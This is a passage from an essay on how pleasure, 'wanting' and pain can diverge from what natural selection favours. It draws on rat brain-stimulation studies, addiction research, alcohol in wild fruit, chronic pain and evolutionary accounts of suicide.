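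Sweeteners do not seem to reduce people's reproductive success much. Someone who enjoys a diet drink and eats enough at dinner gets the taste without the calories and has no fewer descendants as a result. Sugar is the greater danger. The second check, in which the gut detects energy, does not protect against it, because the sugar in an ordinary soft drink does supply energy. The gut would have responded the same way in an ancestor who was short of food, but people can now get far more sugar.

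Pleasure is probably a large part of why people overeat sugar. Much of the resulting illness comes too late in life to have a large effect on fitness, although severe obesity can reduce fertility at younger ages. It is also uncertain how much of the mouse research applies to human diets. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the mouse findings do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

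### Rats that work for brain stimulation

Electrical stimulation of the brain can reward an animal without involving the mouth or gut. The psychologist James Olds discovered this by accident while giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the enclosure where it had received the last shock. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work to stimulate themselves.

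In the experiments described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat could step on a pedal to give its own brain a shock lasting up to half a second. Without any current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times when the electrode was in certain parts of the brain. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger and other basic drives, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. It then slept, and resumed at the same rate when it woke.

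To test whether the rats were pressing out of some compulsion that arose in a small box, Olds had hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. They learned the route almost as quickly as other hungry rats learned it for food. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet had any stimulation that day, so they must have been running for something they had learned to expect. In another experiment, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation. They put up with far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

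Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats one hour a day in which they could press a lever for food. When a second lever provided stimulation of the hypothalamus during the same hour, rats spent so much of the time pressing it that they ate too little to survive, even though food was within reach. The effect of the stimulation clearly conflicted with the ends of natural selection, because a rat that starves can have no more young.

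But the short feeding time was part of the danger. A rat with food available all day could press for hours and still have time to eat. Two years later, Routtenberg and another colleague gave rats an hour's access to food each day and a running wheel instead of an electrode. The rats' weight fell steadily, and within 14 days the researchers had removed all ten from the experiment. Running is a normal activity for a rat, so such a schedule can lead to starvation even without an artificial reward.

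It is harder to say whether the rats pressed the lever for pleasure, because a rat's pressing shows only that something makes it press again. Many researchers have assumed that the rats were pursuing pleasure, and *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)* still defines the reward from brain stimulation as a pleasurable experience.

Some evidence suggests that brain stimulation gives rats an urge rather than satisfaction. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that whenever stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat, the same rats also worked hard to stimulate themselves. If the stimulation had felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, it should have stopped them eating. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, describe an experiment in which thirsty rats received some free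 stimulation and then chose between a path to water and a path to more stimulation. They chose stimulation if tested immediately but water after a long delay. Stimulation apparently creates a desire for more, which soon fades.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp explained self-stimulation by proposing that the electrodes activated a system for seeking, which produces eager anticipation. He thought a different system produces the enjoyment of what the animal finds. On his view, the rat at the lever constantly feels that it is about to get something good.

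### Wanting without liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separate "wanting" from "liking". "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal, whether or not the animal is aware of it. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. They put both words in quotation marks because they infer both processes from behaviour and do not assume a conscious feeling.

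"Liking" shows on the face. Human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. Researchers can measure a rat's "liking" for a sweet solution by counting these movements. They put the solution into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat tastes it whether or not it wants it.

Rats that lose almost all their dopamine can still enjoy food, but would starve with it all around them. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. Berridge expected the rats to stop "liking" sugar, because he then shared the common belief that dopamine produces pleasure. The rats licked their lips at sugar just as before, but they never ate or drank voluntarily and pursued no other reward. The licking was not a fixed reflex, since the rats could learn to find a sweet taste disgusting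 when it became associated with illness.

Conversely, when researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the animals pursued or ate more food but showed no more signs of "liking" it. In 1991, Berridge and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein found that an electric current through the hypothalamus made rats eat but did not increase their facial reactions of pleasure to food.

Research on people supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they have become apathetic about getting such things. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it.

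The parts of the brain that increase "liking" are much smaller. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a few small areas, called hedonic hotspots, and suggests that their fragility may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another. When they injected an opioid-like drug into the front inner part of the olfactory tubercle, near the base of the brain, rats licked their lips more at a weak sugar solution. Injecting the drug further to the side made them lick their lips less. The injections did not cause these reactions before the rats received the sugar, so the hotspot seems to amplify pleasure rather than create it.

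In the most extreme experiment, rats came to "want" something that hurt them. Rats normally touch a metal rod that gives mild electric shocks once or twice and then avoid it. Researchers put such a rod in the cage and used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, each time a rat came near it. These rats hovered over the rod, touched it repeatedly, and even climbed over a barrier to get back to it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. When they paired it with cocaine, rats pursued cocaine and ignored sugar.

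The rats might have put up with the shocks because the light itself felt good. Robinson and Berridge reply that this stimulation does not increase "liking" and that the shocks remained unpleasant. This is some evidence against the possibility, but "liking" is judged from facial reactions to tastes, which are a narrow test of whether light in the amygdala feels pleasant. The evidence from dopamine loss is stronger, because animals that no longer pursue anything still show pleasure reactions.

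Dopamine is also unlikely to fully explain why rats work for brain stimulation. Pallikaras and Shizgal compared experiments in which rats worked for electrical stimulation with others in which they worked for light that activated only dopamine neurons. A drug that prolongs dopamine's action had different effects in the two kinds of experiment. They conclude that dopamine neurons and other nerve fibres influence reward seeking by separate routes that converge later. If this is true, "wanting" could still differ from "liking", but it would have more than one source.

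Researchers dispute how often wanting and liking diverge in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that it departs from liking mainly when drugs or experimenters interfere with dopamine. We would expect this from natural selection, because an animal that regularly pursued things it did not enjoy would have gained little from having pleasures that tracked food and safety. A novel intervention could still separate wanting from liking, even if the mechanism linking them had worked well for millions of years.

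If a rat gives up food to press a lever that electrically stimulates its brain, this is excellent evidence that it was pursuing pleasure, provided the current produces pleasure. If the current mainly produces "wanting", which can occur without pleasure, the rat's behaviour has diverged from both pleasure and fitness. Its motivational system evolved to lead it towards food and mates, but now leads it to a lever that may give it neither nourishment nor enjoyment.

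### Do drugs send false signals?

Drugs can act on the same circuits without surgery. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and Berridge argued in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997) that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as injection, are new in our evolutionary history. The brain normally produces a positive emotion after processing information about something that was associated with fitness, such as a meal or a success. A drug can produce the emotion chemically, falsely signalling that something good for fitness has happened. It can also stimulate "wanting" directly.

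Robinson and Berridge attribute addiction to a change in "wanting". When a vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks, the dopamine system becomes more reactive to the drug and to things associated with it, such as a needle or a particular street. This sensitisation can last for years. Reminders of the drug then trigger sudden strong urges, even if the person enjoys it no more than before. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

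The older explanation is that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to escape the misery of withdrawal. That would still involve valence, but the aim would now be relief rather than pleasure. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief, but point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. They also note that flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to light a cigarette. If the craving came only from going without nicotine, it should build throughout the flight.

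Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or look at pornography. Other patients take far more of their dopamine-raising medicine than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to get it. These patients do not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do.

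People may pursue a drug without feeling any pleasure. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed each equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge see this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. It is doubtful whether cocaine was even an end for these people at that moment, because they did not know they were choosing it.

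The anthropologists Edward Hagen and Roger Sullivan think the idea of false signals leaves out important history. Nicotine, cocaine and several other drugs come from plants that evolved them as poisons against plant-eating animals. Nicotine, for instance, is an effective insecticide. Our ancestors ate plants containing such toxins for millions of years, and we have inherited bitter taste receptors and liver enzymes that protect us from them. Hagen and Sullivan therefore find it puzzling that chemicals that evolved to deter animals reward us. They suggest that people may have benefited from small doses, perhaps because the toxins harmed their parasites more than the people themselves.

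Hagen and colleagues tested this idea in 2014 among the Aka, a foraging people of Central Africa, many of whom smoke heavily and have intestinal worms. Among 206 men, those with more traces of nicotine in their saliva had fewer worms. Two weeks after the researchers gave some men a drug that kills worms, those men had lower nicotine levels than men given a placebo. This suggests that the men smoked less when they had fewer parasites, without necessarily knowing why.

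The study makes a hidden benefit more plausible, but it does not show that such benefits shaped human desires. Tobacco comes from the Americas and reached Africa only a few centuries ago, so any inherited response must have evolved through exposure to other plants. A benefit from small doses also does not make large doses safe. Hagen and Sullivan may be right about chewing a leaf, and Nesse and Berridge may be right about injecting a purified drug, which delivers a far larger dose far faster than any plant could.

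### Alcohol in the forest

Alcohol may not be an entirely new drug for humans. The rivers of alcohol in Fick's remark do not exist, but ripe fruit produces alcohol as it ferments, and our ancestors ate a great deal of fruit.

Maro, Sandel and colleagues (*Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees*, 2025) measured the alcohol in ripe fruit at two chimpanzee sites, Ngogo in Uganda and Taï in Côte d'Ivoire. They weighted each of 20 fruit species by the share of the year's feeding time chimpanzees spent on it. The average was 0.32 per cent alcohol by weight at Ngogo and 0.31 per cent at Taï. A chimpanzee that eats 4.5 kilograms of fruit in a day would take in about 14 grams of alcohol, or 1.4 standard drinks. Because chimpanzees are smaller than people, this is equivalent to roughly two and a half drinks for a 70-kilogram person.

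Maro and colleagues estimated chimpanzees' alcohol intake from their fruit samples and published figures on diet and body weight, without measuring how much any chimpanzee consumed. The alcohol content varied widely between samples. They acknowledge that chimpanzees might avoid the more alcoholic fruit, which would make the estimate too high, or seek it out, which would make it too low.

An attraction to alcohol could have helped our fruit-eating ancestors in several ways. *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption* reviews proposals that its smell guided them to ripe fruit, that it stimulated their appetite and that they used its calories. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas also share a mutation that makes one alcohol-digesting enzyme 40 times as efficient. This suggests that selection made our ancestors better at coping with alcohol, much as Fick would have expected.

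None of this shows that apes ate fruit for the alcohol, since they may have wanted only the sugar. Ordinary beer is also about 12 times as alcoholic as the fruit in the study, and a chimpanzee's 14 grams of alcohol are spread through several kilograms of food. *Human Evolution and Dietary Ethanol* describes the intake at Ngogo as too low to cause drunkenness. But wild chimpanzees will take stronger drink when people supply it. *Tools to tipple* reports that chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea use leaves to soak up fermented palm sap from containers that people have attached to the trees, and that some show signs of being drunk.

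If an attraction to alcohol did evolve in this way, heavy drinking is a mismatch, like overeating sugar. The attraction was suited to alcohol that came in weak doses with a large meal, but brewers and distillers now supply stronger doses without the food.

### Who loses by it?

The effect of drug use on fitness varies far more than its effect on health. Someone who dies of an overdose at 20 loses all the children they might have had. Tobacco kills many more people, but mostly after they have raised their families. Most people who try a drug do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin do, and note that many people who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. None of the research on dopamine compares how many children or grandchildren drug users have with how many similar non-users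 have, so conflict in effect, though certain in some lives, has not been measured in most.

People often take their first drink or dose for pleasure, and many continue for that reason. Pleasure may explain much less of severe addiction. Robinson and Berridge compare the urge to the hunger of a starving person, who can refuse food many times but is unlikely to refuse it every time. Other theorists deny that addiction involves compulsion at all, because addicted people can respond to incentives and sometimes stop. Both sides can accept that addicted people plan. Finding money, locating a dealer and negotiating a purchase take ingenuity, and getting the drug is clearly an end for a person who adjusts their behaviour in this way.

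Drug use is nevertheless an odd sort of end. A couple who decide against children understand what they are giving up and think the life they have chosen is worth it, whereas an addicted person may understand what they are giving up just as well, sincerely want to stop and expect little enjoyment from the next dose, but still go out to buy it.

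## Can pain produce ends that selection did not favour?

People who take a drug to escape withdrawal are seeking relief, and any pain can make a creature seek relief. Doing so usually serves fitness, because pains mostly go with harm, as James pointed out, and the usual way to stop a pain is to get away from its cause. Seeking relief can conflict with fitness when a pain outlasts the danger, or when someone can end the pain without dealing with its cause.

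### What pain adds to a reflex

A reflex pulls the hand off a hot stove before the burn hurts, but pain also seems to help people notice injuries and illnesses. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin (2003), in *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, report that people who have never felt pain often die in childhood because they fail to notice such problems. A genetic study with the same title describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the wounds. When she was four, she broke a bone in her foot, but doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks.

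Teaching can partly make up for the lack of pain. The girl had stopped biting her fingers by the age of five because adults had reasoned with her. But nobody thinks to teach a child to keep shifting position. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, point out that people without pain don't make the small movements that protect skin and joints from steady pressure, and so damage both.

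Most people born without pain have abnormal nerves, so they lack the signals of damage as well as the unpleasant feeling. We therefore can't learn from their injuries what the feeling contributes. Nagasako and colleagues also discuss a five-year-old girl whose nerves looked normal under an electron microscope. She could detect heat and cold, and she grimaced and pulled away from a pinprick or hot water, but she was indifferent if the pricking continued. She had also broken bones without apparent pain, so her reflexes did not keep her safe.

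Brain surgery has had a similar effect on some adults. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) recounts that patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain said the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. They still flinched from painful stimuli, often more than before.

In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, patients seem to feel pain without minding it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first in 1928, a woman who could tell sharp from dull but hardly reacted to being pricked, pinched or struck, and never tried to avoid it. In *Asymbolia for pain* (1988), Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda described six more patients, all with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. According to Gerrans, these patients did not withdraw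 from painful stimuli or react normally to threatening gestures, and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that pain protects us because its unpleasantness makes us care about damage and learn to avoid it. The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that patients with pain asymbolia have lost something broader, the capacity to care about their bodily integrity. Their indifference to threats favours Klein's account, because a threatened injury does not yet hurt. On either account, someone who feels pain wants relief only if the pain also matters to them.

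The evidence from asymbolia is thin. Some patients had trouble with language, and some said that a pinprick did not hurt at all, so they may not have felt pain. The link with the insula is also doubtful. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man called Roger, who had lost 90 per cent of his insula and nearly all of two other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. He kept his hand in ice-cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain ratings reached the top of the scale in three of his four trials. Roger's case shows that someone can suffer from pain without most of the insula, though it does not show that asymbolia is unreal.

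### Why most alarms can be false

Much of the pain people feel seems out of proportion to any danger. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) compares the body's defences to smoke detectors, which often go off when there is no fire. People put up with false alarms because a detector that never gave one might also miss a real fire.

Suppose a walker feels a twinge in the ankle, which may mean that walking on will injure it. Resting always prevents the injury but lowers fitness by 1 unit, whether or not the danger is real. Walking on lowers fitness by 100 units if the danger is real and has no effect if it isn't. If the chance of injury is *p*, walking on lowers fitness by 100*p* units on average, so resting is better whenever *p* exceeds 1 per cent. The table gives the results for 1,000 such twinges.

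| Chance of injury each time | Cost of always resting | Average cost of never resting | Unnecessary rests if the walker always rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 500 | 995 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 980 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 900 |

When the chance of injury is 2 per cent, a walker who always rests does so unnecessarily 980 times in 1,000, but still loses only half as much fitness as one who never rests.

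Nesse's example is a noise that might come from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile if the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse says that 99 per cent of these flights will be false alarms. That is true only of noises right at the threshold, because a louder rustle or a growl is more likely to come from a lion. Better information would also reduce false alarms without making the animal less safe.

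A useless pain on one occasion is no evidence that pain has diverged from the ends of selection. A walker who rests an uninjured ankle because it hurts loses a little reproductive fitness that day, but may have inherited the best available rule for deciding when to rest. To establish a conflict, we would need to show that another available rule would have given the walker higher fitness overall.

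The false-alarm argument works best when responding to pain does little harm. If a pain keeps someone in bed for a month, responding may do 30 units of harm instead of 1. Responding to prevent an injury that would do 100 units of harm is then worthwhile only if the chance of injury is above 30 per cent. False alarms can therefore explain frequent brief pains more easily than a pain that lasts for years.

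### Does it pay to stay sensitive after an injury?

Many animals remain unusually sensitive long after an injury, which biologists call sensitisation. In *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk*, Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014) tested whether sensitisation helps squid survive. They cut the tip off one arm of some squid, a common injury in the wild. Some of these squid first received an anaesthetic, which prevented sensitisation. Six hours later, all the injured squid swam normally, and the researchers put them with black sea bass, which eat squid.

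The fish pursued injured squid from further away than uninjured ones, whether or not the squid had received the anaesthetic, responding to a difference that the researchers could not measure. The injured squid that had not received the anaesthetic were sensitised and began their defences earlier. *Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain* (Lee, 2014) reports that about 45 per cent of these squid survived, compared with less than 25 per cent of the injured squid that had received the anaesthetic. The anaesthetic did not reduce the survival of uninjured squid, so it was probably not harmful in itself.

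The first of these groups had only 20 squid and the second had 16, so the percentages amount to about nine survivors in the first and at most three in the second. The experiment also covered only a single encounter, a few hours after the injury. It is good evidence that sensitisation can benefit an animal for a time, but it doesn't show that staying sensitive for months does. It also doesn't show that the squid felt pain, and Crook and colleagues do not claim that they did.

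Lister, Bouchard and colleagues (2020) asked in *Chronic pain produces hypervigilance to predator odor in mice* whether lasting pain might also protect mammals. Their mice could reach food by a short route or a long one. Williams (2023), who took part in the research, explains in *Pain* that when the short route smelled of fox, mice with a lasting nerve injury were much more likely than other mice to take the long one. The detour would be sensible if a fox were near but would otherwise waste time. The mice were exposed only to the smell, so the experiment measured their caution but not whether it helped them survive.

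In a later experiment, mice with nerve injuries were also wary of harmless things. Natsi, Valkanou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behavioral response to predator odor in neuropathic pain in mice*, found that these mice stayed restless for longer than healthy mice after smelling fox urine, and that they reacted to plain water in much the same way as to the urine. They also spent less time in the light half of a two-part box, a common sign of anxiety in mice. Natsi and colleagues conclude that such anxiety could be an evolved protection for injured animals, but a damaged nervous system might also produce anxiety that does not protect the animal.

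Heightened sensitivity to pain can last a large part of a mouse's life. *Trauma primes brain to overreact to stress*, from the European Animal Research Association, describes mice that had recovered from an injury to one hind paw and then smelled a predator. They showed exaggerated fear, and both hind paws hurt for more than six months. Since the second paw had never been injured, its pain was not protecting a wound. The pain might have made the mice more careful in a dangerous place, but it would also have made moving about and feeding harder.

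### When pain does not stop

Nesse and Schulkin think much chronic pain is a failure of regulation. Repeated injury can mean that an animal is in a dangerous place and needs more protection, so it makes sense for each painful episode to make the next one easier to trigger. The weakness is that greater sensitivity leads to more pain, which increases sensitivity further.

Pain can escalate abruptly when it sensitises the body to further pain. Suppose each bout of pain causes half a further bout on average. One injury then leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2 bouts in total. If each bout causes 0.9 of another, the total is 10. If each causes one or more, the total grows without limit, and the pain can continue long after the injury has healed. Nesse and Schulkin speculate that selection has favoured additional systems to prevent this runaway process, and that chronic pain may develop when these systems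 fail or drugs disrupt them. They add that pain can lead to depression, which can increase sensitivity to pain.

Such failures are common. Nesse and Schulkin report that 10 per cent of Americans have severe chronic back pain, which causes more years of disability than any other condition. Natsi and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of people have pain from damaged or diseased nerves. Nesse and Schulkin suggest that excessive pain is more common than deficient pain because it harms fitness less.

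Modern life may also prolong pain. Williams describes a hypothesis that when other people provide food and safety, someone in pain can stay inactive for so long that the inactivity keeps the pain going. An animal that has to forage can't stay inactive that long, and its brain suppresses some of the pain when it must move. In support, Williams notes that exercise seems to reduce sensitisation in rodents, but acknowledges that evidence for the hypothesis is hard to obtain. Nesse and Schulkin would like to see studies of hunter-gatherers, which could show how much chronic pain is due to modern conditions.

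If the hypothesis is right, people who rest a back that has already healed are in a conflict in effect whenever resting makes them lose work, a partner or time with their children that would have raised their fitness. Many of them would gladly pursue these things if moving didn't hurt. They may even know that their back has healed and still feel the pain.

### Relief without healing

Someone with a toothache may be very grateful for a pill that numbs the tooth but does nothing for the decay. The appeal of such painkillers is good evidence that people want relief from pain for its own sake. People usually want a healthy tooth as well, and may put up with painful treatment to get one.

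Painkillers often do no harm, as we would expect if many pains are false alarms. They can even raise fitness, for instance by letting an exhausted parent sleep. But a person who takes one may not know whether their pain is a false alarm. Nesse and Schulkin cite evidence that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints, which then deteriorate faster. This harms their health, but mostly too late in life to greatly reduce their number of descendants.

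Relieving pain now can also increase it later. Nesse and Schulkin cite an experiment in which repeated doses of morphine prolonged rats' pain after surgery. If the same happens in people, a patient who wants as little pain as possible overall might do better to accept more of it at first. In that case, the drug would work against the patient's own aim, whatever its effect on fitness.

### Foresight and the wish to escape pain

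People seek relief from mental pain too. Nesse and Schulkin suggest that low mood can help people withdraw from hopeless efforts, and that the pain of exclusion may help them keep their place in a group. They also mention the hypothesis that the wish to escape mental pain is the crucial common factor in suicide.

Humphrey gave an evolutionary account of suicide in 2018. Other animals try to escape pain but, as far as we know, do not understand that they will die. Humans can foresee their own deaths, and Humphrey argued that suicide arises when people use this foresight to escape pain. On this account, selection favoured pain because it protects the body, and foresight because it helps people plan. Selection never favoured suicide itself, which is a tragic byproduct of the two together.

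Anyone who dies by suicide loses every later chance to have children or help relatives, so selection should have strongly favoured whatever prevented it. In *The Evolution of Suicide* (2018), the psychologist C. A. Soper argues that humans therefore evolved safeguards against suicide. This would help explain why the great majority of people who suffer severe pain do not take their own lives, even though they understand death.

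Other researchers dispute parts of this account. The philosopher David Peña-Guzmán has questioned whether humans are the only animals capable of suicide. Hagen, who studied smoking among the Aka, thinks some suicidal behaviour expresses a desperate need for help and is not an attempt to escape. The psychologist Denys deCatanzaro proposed that selection would not oppose suicide in people who could no longer contribute to their own or their relatives' reproduction. His proposal is hard to reconcile with suicide among the young, and people in despair often badly underestimate how much others need them.

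The idea of evolved safeguards is also hard to test. Fear of death, love for other people and religious prohibitions all discourage suicide, but each could have arisen for other reasons. If we say the safeguards worked whenever someone goes on living and failed whenever someone dies by suicide, no observation could refute the theory.

Even if Humphrey is right, suicide is usually not a considered choice of relief over reproduction. Severe distress narrows people's thinking and makes them expect, often wrongly, that the distress will never end. Most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide, and treatment and support help many of them to recover. Despair can also keep people from seeing much of what they would lose, so such a death is not a clear case of someone knowingly acting against the ends that selection favoured.

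### Pain that people enjoy

People sometimes seek out feelings they would normally avoid. Chillies contain a chemical that acts on the nerve endings that detect painful heat, so the mouth feels as if it is burning. Sad music can bring tears to people who have lost nothing. In *Glad to Be Sad, and Other Examples of Benign Masochism*, the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues (2013) surveyed people about these and many other experiences that are unpleasant at first, and found that enjoyment of them was common.

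Rozin and colleagues propose that the pleasure comes from realising that the burn is a false alarm and the body has been fooled. This fits the finding that many people who like such experiences like them best when they are only just bearable, since a weak alarm would leave little to overcome. It would also explain Rozin's earlier observation that dogs and pigs in a Mexican village still preferred food without chilli, even though they regularly ate leftovers containing it. They were used to the burn but presumably did not know it was harmless.

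It is uncertain whether chilli eaters enjoy pain. According to the blog Conscious Entities, the philosopher Sascha Fink claims that regular eaters find the burn painful but not unpleasant. The blog replies that the burn may have become too mild to count as pain. But some people prefer a burn they can only just bear, which suggests that it is not mild for them. They may find the burn unpleasant and enjoy withstanding it. Either way, chilli eaters differ from patients with asymbolia, who don't mind pain but don't particularly want it.

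Selection probably never favoured a taste for burning mouths as such, so enjoyed pain is a plausible example of an end that selection did not favour. But it is a poor example of an end whose effects conflict with those selection favours, because eating a hot curry or listening to a sad song rarely reduces the number of descendants a person has. This may be because, as Rozin and colleagues propose, the pleasure depends on knowing that there is no real danger, in which case it should disappear when the danger is real.

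### Does pain or pleasure conflict more with fitness?

Pain produces a difference of aim as easily as pleasure does, but conflicts in effect seem to arise more readily from pleasure. One reason is that when a couple uses contraception, their bodies give no signal that sex has failed to produce a child. If someone numbs a pain, by contrast, the injury remains, and if it gets worse it will often hurt again or make part of the body hard to use. These further signals can correct the mistake, much as signals from the gut correct the tongue's response to sweetness.

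The desire for relief is also easier to satisfy than the desire for pleasure. Someone whose headache has gone no longer needs a pill, but someone who has just enjoyed a meal or a game may soon look for another. Most pains protect the body, so ignoring them reduces fitness only if the damage affects survival or reproduction. Labour pain is an exception because it comes from birth itself. If Burley's account of hidden ovulation is right, fear of that pain once led women to avoid conceiving. An anaesthetic now removes much of the pain without preventing the birth, so it may reduce the conflict between avoiding pain and reproducing.

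When pain conflicts with fitness, it may be harder to resist than pleasure. Missing an injury can reduce fitness far more than missing a meal, so selection would have favoured making severe pain almost impossible to ignore. Chronic pain can dominate a person's life for decades, and it can lead to suicide. Pleasure still probably accounts for more lost descendants, because far more people limit their families with contraception than suffer either of these outcomes, though nobody seems to have compared the two.
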